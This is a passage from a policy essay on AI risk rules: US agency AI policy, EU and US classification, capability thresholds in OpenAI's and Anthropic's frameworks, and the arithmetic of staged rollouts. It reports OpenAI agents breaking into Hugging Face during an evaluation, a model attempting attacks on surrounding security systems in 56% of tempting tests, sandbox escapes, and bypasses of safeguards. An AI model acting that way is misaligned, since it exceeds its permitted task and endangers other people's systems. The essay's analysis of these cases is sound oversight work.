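An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, with two exceptions. A pilot of limited scale and duration needs only the chief AI officer's certification, though it must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

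The agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

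Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 12% of them, or roughly 430, as high-impact. They initially presumed that another 110 were high-impact but then moved them out of the category, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four that stayed. Many agencies said the AI was not a "principal basis" for any decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policies, thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. However, that question would also bring in many minor tools, such as one that summarises a file for an official who then reads the whole file.

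In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, defended a narrow reading of "principal basis". *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports OPM's view that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM worried that overly cautious agencies were treating all AI in hiring as high-impact and losing efficiency and quality as a result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that software could summarise and recommend candidates, obviously influencing who gets the job, and still be exempt from the minimum practices.

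OPM's reading makes sense when an official checks the evidence and could defend the decision without the software, because the official has then arguably made the decision. But M-25-21 says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and an official who approves 200 recommendations in an afternoon probably hasn't evaluated the reasoning behind each one. Under OPM's reading, the classification depends on how well people supervise the software, which an agency can't learn from a description of the procedure.

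### A ban with a waiver

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adds bans to the OMB test. Its Directive 139-08 forbids officials from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. It also forbids improper large-scale monitoring of individuals and improper "predictions of emotional state or future behavior". A revision that took effect in September 2026 kept these bans but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", as MeriTalk reports. The officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy.

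Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. The requirement to follow government-wide policy only partly addresses this. If DHS waives one of OMB's minimum practices, OMB's rules on reporting and yearly recertification should still apply. But OMB's memo M-25-21 contains no list of forbidden uses, so it appears to set no conditions for waiving the department's own bans.

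There is a case for allowing waivers, because the people who write a ban cannot foresee every use. A ban on predicting emotions, for example, might prevent a detention centre from using software that recognises when a detainee is suicidal. A waiver limited to that system, for a fixed period and with a public explanation, would solve the problem, but the revised directive doesn't require those limits. An early test may come from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would allow it to monitor a million people and identify potential crimes in advance. ICE told Wilkinson that it would assess any AI in the contract for consistency with the directive. Outsiders may find that hard to verify, since Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*,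 argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

The revision also limited mandatory human oversight to high-impact uses. The earlier directive had required it for any AI used for significant or final agency decisions, and for AI that affected safety or rights. The new rule is circular when combined with OPM's reasoning, because careful human review takes a use out of the high-impact category and so removes the requirement for human oversight. If the review later became careless, the use should return to the high-impact category, but that would require somebody to notice the change.

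### Three hard cases

The differences between the methods are easiest to see in uses that their authors did not have foremost in mind.

| Use | EU list | US effects test | EU bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot as therapist | Usually misses it | Misses it if a company runs the chatbot | Reach only manipulation or exploitation that does significant harm |
| Software that proposes targets | No effect if purely military | No effect on national security systems | No effect if purely military |
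| Driver assistance treated as a driver | Can apply the label, but vehicle law sets the duties | Reaches federal agencies' vehicles at most | None applies |

Suppose someone with depression talks every night to a general-purpose chatbot. Its provider describes it as an assistant for writing and research, so its intended purpose is not therapy and no category in Annex III covers it. A specialised app that claims to treat depression would probably count as a medical device, and it would be high-risk if device law required an outside assessment. The stricter rules therefore apply to the app designed for patients and not to the general chatbot, which may have far more distressed users. The US Food and Drug Administration also starts from intended use, though some states have laws that address chatbots directly.

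The EU list also oddly classes a companion app as high-risk if it detects sadness in the user's voice, because it infers emotion from biometric data, but not if it detects the same sadness in typed messages. The Commission cannot easily fill this gap because it may add new uses only within the eight existing areas. It would have to argue that a chatbot's companionship is an essential service, or ask the legislature to change the law.

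The American test misses the chatbot for a different reason. Even if a federal agency ran the chatbot, a comforting or harmful reply is not obviously the basis for a decision, because the harm comes from the conversation itself. If the Department of Veterans Affairs offered a chatbot as treatment, the presumption for health care would apply, but it might not cover a general assistant that a veteran happened to confide in. A total ban on therapy by chatbot would cover all these cases, but it would also deny that therapy to people who have no other help.

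Targeting software, which gives an officer a list of proposed targets to approve or reject one by one, is the clearest gap. The AI Act doesn't apply to purely military software. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for attacks that could seriously injure people is high-impact, but it excludes national security systems, which by statute include those used to command forces or built into a weapon. The Pentagon has its own weapons review instead.

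Even without the exclusions, the officer's approval would make it harder to class the software as high-stakes. Under OPM's reasoning about hiring, the software would not be a principal basis for the strike if the officer had independently reviewed the evidence. A ban on relying solely on AI, like the one at DHS, would also permit the strike, because the officer had approved it. Both rules depend on whether the officer had the time and information to disagree. Europe's exception for preparatory tasks has a better safeguard because it excludes systems that profile people, however many officials review the output. A system that only identifies buildings might still qualify for the exception.

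The manual for a car with driver assistance requires the driver to watch the road, but the car steers so well that some drivers look at their phones. Under an amendment from July 2026, AI used solely for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. Steering software is clearly in the second group. It can also be dangerous when it works exactly as designed, because it may leave a situation to a driver who has stopped watching.

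Providers must consider foreseeable misuse of this kind only after their system is classed as high-risk. Even that duty does not apply directly to cars, because the Act places vehicle-approval law in a group of product laws where most of its requirements take effect only indirectly, when the Commission writes new vehicle rules. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if it moves vehicles and could seriously injure people, but this matters only for government fleets. An agency might also argue that a car is a common commercial product with embedded AI, which the memo excludes from its definition of an AI system. Nobody has proposed a ban in either text, and a ban would be a poor remedy because the same software can prevent crashes when the driver is attentive.

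### Whether the harm can be reversed

Article 7 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome when it adds a use to Annex III, but providers don't apply this test when they classify their own systems. Under the same clause, an outcome that harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to correct or reverse. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens one of those three things, so the outcome nearly always counts as not easily reversible. This category includes both a death and a benefit payment that arrives two weeks late because of a software error.

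This prevents companies from arguing that their product is harmless because they can compensate the victims. But the criterion also can't separate the uses that most need proof before deployment from those where a quick correction would do. Software that refuses housing benefit and software that sends ambulances are both on the list with the same duties, even though an agency can repay the benefit if it acts before the tenant loses the flat, and nobody can undo the harm caused by a late ambulance.

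M-25-21 does not include reversibility in its test for high-impact uses. The closest requirements are for appeals and fail-safes, which apply after a use has been classed as high-impact. The exemption for pilots does not depend on reversibility either, and it treats a pilot that helps to diagnose cancer the same as one that sorts letters. The bans in Article 5 also apply whether or not the effects can be reversed. An employer who used a camera to guess an employee's mood would break the law even if they deleted the guess the same day.

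Agencies could add a question about reversibility to the impact assessments they already write. They would have to state how long it takes to undo a wrong output, who is harmed in the meantime and what harm remains afterwards. For the housing benefit, the answers might justify a fast appeal and a rule that nobody loses a home while an appeal is pending. For ambulance dispatch, they would justify much more testing before deployment.

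## Capability thresholds and how cautious they are

In AI policy, "threshold" can mean either a limit on dangerous capability (a danger threshold) or a minimum level of proven performance (a reliability threshold).

A cautious developer sets a danger threshold low so that safeguards begin early, while a cautious buyer sets a reliability threshold high, requiring more evidence that the system works before anyone depends on it. A company that announces a "higher threshold" may therefore have become stricter or more lenient, depending on which kind it means.

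The same ability can be subject to both a danger threshold and a reliability threshold. Suppose a model finds 40% of the security flaws that testers have hidden in a program. That may be enough to cross a danger threshold and make the model too capable for public release, because a criminal needs only one flaw to break in. But the model could still be too unreliable for a bank that hoped to replace its security team, since the bank would need it to find far more than 40% of the flaws.

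Testers also have to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities in danger tests and overestimating its dependability in reliability tests. A danger test should measure the most that a determined person could get out of the model, so half-hearted testing makes it look safer than it is. In the public log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In a reliability test, testers who choose easy cases or report the best of several attempts make the system look more dependable than its users will find it.

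### When to act on a suspicion

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its new model is dangerous. If it adds safeguards and the model turns out to be harmless, it has paid for a false alarm. If it adds none and the model is dangerous, it has made a miss. Adding safeguards then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and leaving them out has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). The developer should act when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to:

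*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the developer should act once danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger reaches 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. A developer who waits for proof in the second case is implicitly treating a miss as far less serious than it is.

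The loss assigned to a miss should include only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent half of it, the loss falls from 99 to 49.5 and the developer should act at a probability of about 2%. If the loss from a miss stays at 99 but the safeguards are burdensome enough to raise the loss from a false alarm to 20, the threshold rises to about 17%. Different precautions therefore need different thresholds. Logging what a model does takes so little effort that a slight suspicion justifies it, but keeping a useful medical model out of hospitals for a year requires better evidence. Isakov and colleagues applied similar reasoning to drug trials when they recommended a more lenient limit for pancreatic cancer than for prostate cancer.

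The formula gives an exact trigger, but its inputs are uncertain. The probability is usually an expert's opinion. With losses of 1 and 99, the trigger is 1%, so an expert who estimates 0.5% and one who estimates 2% will disagree about what to do. The losses also depend on who counts them. If the public would lose 99 from a miss but the developer only 9, because most of the victims are strangers, the developer's own trigger rises to 10%. The developer could then act much too late, from the public's point of view, without ignoring any evidence.

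### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A model at the framework's High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The company has several times treated a model as having reached a capability level before it was sure that it had. In July 2025 it classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out web tasks, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

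GPT-6 Astra went further. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.
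- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. In response, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the environments in which it tested the model, and monitored all the model's actions as an agent. It took these steps on suspicion, which the formula supports when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

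On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI had classed as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking this test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and, starting from an ordinary user account, gained full control of the operating system.

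This is strong evidence of a dangerous skill. But the first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to use its judgement and chose the stricter label. A company under more commercial pressure might have insisted on more examples, and outsiders would have found it hard to object.

The Critical label does not forbid release. Before releasing Astra in stages, OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, which in effect applied a reliability threshold to them. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitors have to catch the remaining 8.5%. If a filter also missed 8.5% of forbidden requests, independently of the model, only about 0.7% would get through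 both. But a trick that gets past the model may well get past the filter too, so the real figure could be much higher.

### Anthropic's thresholds and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 originally paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 safeguards on use are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for them.

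In February, Anthropic (2026) was still uncertain about the risk from its models, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". It explained that the models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

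Ambiguity does not justify leaving out safeguards that are practical to adopt, and Anthropic adopted them. The difficulty is with stopping, the most burdensome precaution. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

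Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest security requirements alone, and it had found governments slow to act. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

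The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

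The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning, since pausing alone may achieve least in that situation. But the same situation most worries people who want companies to bind themselves, because a pledge to pause makes a difference only when a company has a strong reason to continue, and competition provides one. The pledge may also have influenced other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and a weaker policy could spread in the same way.

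Anthropic can reply that describing its plans accurately was better than making a promise it expected to break. That is a fair defence of the wording, but the new policy still gives the public less protection than the old one appeared to offer.

### Proposals from November 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. By November it had used that freedom to move the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Anthropic still paused after dropping the pledge, but it chose the delay itself and can end it on its own judgement.

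Anthropic's chief executive wants legal limits on AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. The Greek news site InfoCom summarises his five proposed rules in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). One would make it possible to block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Anthropic dropped a similar pledge mainly because it did not bind competitors, as this rule would. Another rule would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. When Amodei made similar arguments in September, critics worried that tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies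 more influence over the standards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Before the first, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

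OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity tends to fall gradually as models improve, so it can show progress even after models get full marks on ordinary tests.

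Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a danger threshold, though. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Because perplexity measures general ability, two models with the same value could differ greatly in how well they attack computers. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

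### How long a reliability test must be

For rare failures, a short formula gives the amount of testing that a reliability threshold requires. Suppose a self-driving car has to show that its rate of fatal crashes is below some rate *R* per mile, and that it drives *n* miles without one. If its true rate were exactly *R*, the chance of this would be (1 − *R*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*Rn*) when *R* is small. The tester wants an unsafe car to have little chance of passing by luck. At a confidence level *C*, that chance should be at most 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

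*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3, so a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

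A more cautious regulator could ask for 99% confidence, which raises the distance to about 420 million miles. If one death occurred during the test, the car would need about 435 million miles in total to reach even 95% confidence. The formula also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, so if the developer rewrites the software halfway, each version has arguably been tested for only half the distance.

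Such a test protects the public from unsafe cars, but it also rejects most of the good ones:

| True death rate of the car | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half that of human drivers | 22% |
| One tenth that of human drivers | 74% |

A car that would halve road deaths therefore fails the test nearly four times in five. Where the existing alternative already kills people, a very conservative reliability threshold also leads to deaths, as the RAND estimate of lives lost to delay suggests. Regulators can shorten the test by counting a more common outcome, such as injuries. If injuries of a certain kind are a hundred times as frequent as deaths, 2.75 million miles are enough to compare injury rates. Regulators then have to assume that a car that avoids those injuries also avoids deaths.

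The same arithmetic applies to good results from AI laboratories. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but zero failures in, say, 100 tests would rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The situations were designed to tempt the model, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, though the test doesn't measure by how much.

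### Success half the time and success nearly always

The required success rate can matter as much as the difficulty of the task. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work independently, gives each model a "time horizon", the length of task it completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in spring 2026, the horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 3 hours at 80%.

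Few people would give important work to an assistant that fails one time in five. METR's method fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and if a single curve ran through both of these points, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows how much the headline figure shrinks when people need reliable results. Anthropic made a similar argument about fully autonomous weapons in its dispute with the Pentagon.

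The 50% horizon is more relevant to a danger threshold because an attacker can usually try again. With a 50% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A policy that used the 80% horizon for both danger and deployment thresholds would underestimate what attackers could do and still be too lenient for many high-stakes uses.

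### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is one example. Similarly, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

When a test for a danger threshold is saturated, the cautious response is to presume that the model has crossed the threshold until someone shows otherwise. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require a positive case that each model was far enough from the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a conservative threshold should. The presumption becomes harder to maintain as safeguards become more expensive, because every new model triggers them and nobody can tell which models need them.

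With reliability thresholds, saturation is more likely to mislead people into using a system too early. A perfect score on a 20-question test rules out only failure rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. It rules out even less if the questions were in the model's training data.

### Thresholds that their authors can move

Voluntary thresholds are also weak because the company that has to meet them can rewrite them. Anthropic changed its policy repeatedly before February 2026. In October 2024 it replaced a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently with a "checkpoint" that would trigger only further tests and preparation. It also gave up a fixed sixfold safety margin, saying that nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set one. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection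 against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic also tightened its policy by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and later one for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It gave technical reasons for loosening the others, and several are plausible. Thresholds need revision to stay current, so revising them does not by itself prove bad faith. But outsiders have little way to tell whether a change was made for scientific or commercial reasons when the company that benefits from it also writes the explanation. Anthropic's public changelog at least lets people see what changed.

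### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object to the whole approach. They think AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering without keeping their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Someone other than the developer must first set the level of acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that developers' frameworks instead refer to undefined events such as a "large-scale catastrophe", without a number that anyone could check.

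They contrast this with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to state how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. The right-hand column below applies the formula for failure-free testing to the weakest performance that each level permits:

| Level | Highest permitted failure rate | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
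| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

On its own, Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% for forbidden requests would only just fall within the lowest level. The comparison is a little unfair, because the testers were trying to defeat the model and OpenAI has other layers of protection. Even so, a result that counts as good in AI can fall far short of what counts as good in a power station's control room.

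Khlaaf and Myers West also object to who makes the decision. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and the public's representatives should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people a year, close to the American rate of road deaths. Because that limit is specific, people can dispute it directly. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military uses, where they think companies use talk of an arms race with China to justify standards that engineers would reject elsewhere.

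Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is most convincing for specific uses such as targeting software. An armed force can count how often the software marks the wrong building, and a legislature can set a limit on those errors before anyone fields it. The argument is less convincing for the misuse of general-purpose models. Attackers adapt, so a thousand failed attempts last month are little evidence about the next one, and nobody knows in advance which systems they will attack. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss many fears about future capabilities as speculative. That view has become hard to defend in cybersecurity since Astra found unknown flaws by itself and OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

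The point about who decides is more durable, because someone has to decide how much weight to give false alarms and misses. At present developers largely make that decision, although people unconnected to them would bear much of the harm from a miss.

They also reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical AI, arguing that machines fail in different and less predictable ways. Their position would rule out the benchmark in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and it seems too strict for cars. If driverless cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, replacing the drivers saves lives, however the crashes happen. But an average can hide a new kind of risk. A faulty software update could affect every car in a fleet on the same morning, while a driver who falls asleep endangers only the people nearby.

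## Staged rollout: how it works and what it misses

However well a developer sets its thresholds, tests before release leave some faults for a staged rollout to find. A full rollout has five stages, though a developer can merge or skip some. The table uses the example of software that decides which emergency callers get an ambulance first:

| Stage | Evidence the gate asks for | What withdrawal requires |
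|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on old calls | It ranks the calls correctly, including rare kinds | Nothing, since nobody relies on it |
| Running in the background on live calls | It does at least as well as the dispatchers | Turning off a log |
| Small vetted group: one ambulance station | No serious errors that staff failed to catch | Staff who still know the old procedure |
| Wider release under limits: the whole city, but only for less urgent calls | Enough use to reveal rare errors | An old system that can take over at once |
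| General release | No further gate, only monitoring | The same, with enough dispatchers still employed |

In the background stage, often called "shadow mode", the software records what it would do with each call while dispatchers decide as before, so its mistakes hurt nobody. This works for separate decisions but not for chatbots or agents, because a chatbot's reply affects the person's next message and each step an agent takes changes the situation it faces next. For these systems, simulation can partly replace shadow mode. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's programming agent, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

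Releasing a system to a vetted group can show whether it is useful and how often it goes wrong for well-meaning users. It reveals little about deliberate misuse, because the developer has picked people who are unlikely to attempt it. Evidence about misuse has to come from testers who act as attackers.

### Exposure and detection

The harm that a fault does before the developer removes it is roughly:

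Expected harm = users × harm rate per user-day × days to detect and withdraw

A user-day is one person using the system for one day. Suppose a fault seriously harms one person per million user-days, and the developer needs five days to notice the problem and withdraw the system. The expected number of people harmed is 5 if the system has 1 million daily users, and 500 if it has 100 million.

Small stages keep that number down but make rare faults hard to find. By the formula for failure-free testing, a 95% chance of seeing such a harm even once takes about 3 million user-days:

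| Users | Time to reach 3 million user-days | Expected harms during a five-day reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 days | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 3 days | 5 |
| 100 million | 43 minutes | 500 |

A two-week trial with 10,000 people would have only about a 13% chance of revealing the fault.

Growing in steps works much better. Suppose the developer admits 10,000 people, then 100,000, then 1 million, with two weeks at each step. It stops admitting people at the first harm and withdraws the system five days later. The expected number of people harmed is about 2.4, compared with about 500 if it had released the system to 100 million people on the first day. Everyone else has to wait six weeks for access.

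This calculation assumes that the developer hears of every harm and recognises it. If it hears of only one in ten, there is about a 21% chance that it will receive no reports during the six weeks and the fault will pass into general release. Some harms are also hard to attribute to the system. A user's breakdown might have happened without the chatbot, so one case would prove little, and the developer would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

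Adding more users to a rollout doesn't help detect harms that develop slowly. If 10 million people use a chatbot for two weeks, they produce 140 million user-days, but a harm that takes six months to develop cannot appear in that time. The developer could keep following its earliest users after general release, but in the six-week rollout they would be only six weeks ahead of everyone else. By the time they had used the model for six months, the developer might have replaced it.

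### How long real stages last

Actual releases vary widely in the length of their stages and in what the developer restricts:

| Model | Date | Who or what | Time since previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Version with 124 million parameters | – |
| | May 2019 | 355 million | About 3 months |
| | 20 August 2019 | 774 million | About 3 months |
| | 5 November 2019 | Full version, 1.5 billion | 77 days |
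| Claude Mythos | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations | – |
| | 2 June 2026 | About 150 more | 56 days |
| | 9 June 2026 | Public version with safeguards, Fable 5 | 7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations | – |
| | Soon afterwards | Paying users | Days, as planned |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Restricted initial access | – |

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, by model size rather than by number of users. According to *The Model Too Dangerous to Release* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for disinformation and spam. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers approved of the precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

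In August 2019, OpenAI planned to publish the largest version of GPT-2 within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It stated this condition in advance but did not specify how much misuse would be too much. Meanwhile, VentureBeat reported that Cornell University researchers had found that more than 70% of people who read GPT-2's text thought it credible as a *New York Times* article. OpenAI released the largest version in November. Larger models were already available by then, and OpenAI explained that it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a complete test case. Because OpenAI published the model's weights at each stage, it could withhold the next version but could not recall those it had already released.

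Anthropic controlled access to the Claude Mythos Preview model itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. The restriction gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model, which Anthropic expected other companies to develop within 6 to 12 months.

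Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in less than two months. They also learned that verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the slow part. This affects how long such a stage should last, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need "highly robust safeguards", and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it released Fable 5, which combined a Mythos-class model with new filters. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. But "highly robust" is not a numerical threshold, and outsiders could not tell whether the model had met it.

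### Withdrawing a model in an afternoon

Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models could identify the same flaws.

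Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new frontier model. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point is sound if, as Anthropic suspects, no model can fully resist bypasses. The government's letter had given no details of its concern.

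Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The withdrawal had also left defenders without Mythos 5, and the first American organisations regained access only after the government approved it on 26 June.

A company can take a model running on its own computers offline within hours, but in this case nobody had agreed beforehand which findings would justify that. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. If developers and governments accepted such a scale, they could decide how to respond to each score before the next release.

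Governments can also impose a stage before general release. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Separate stages for separate powers

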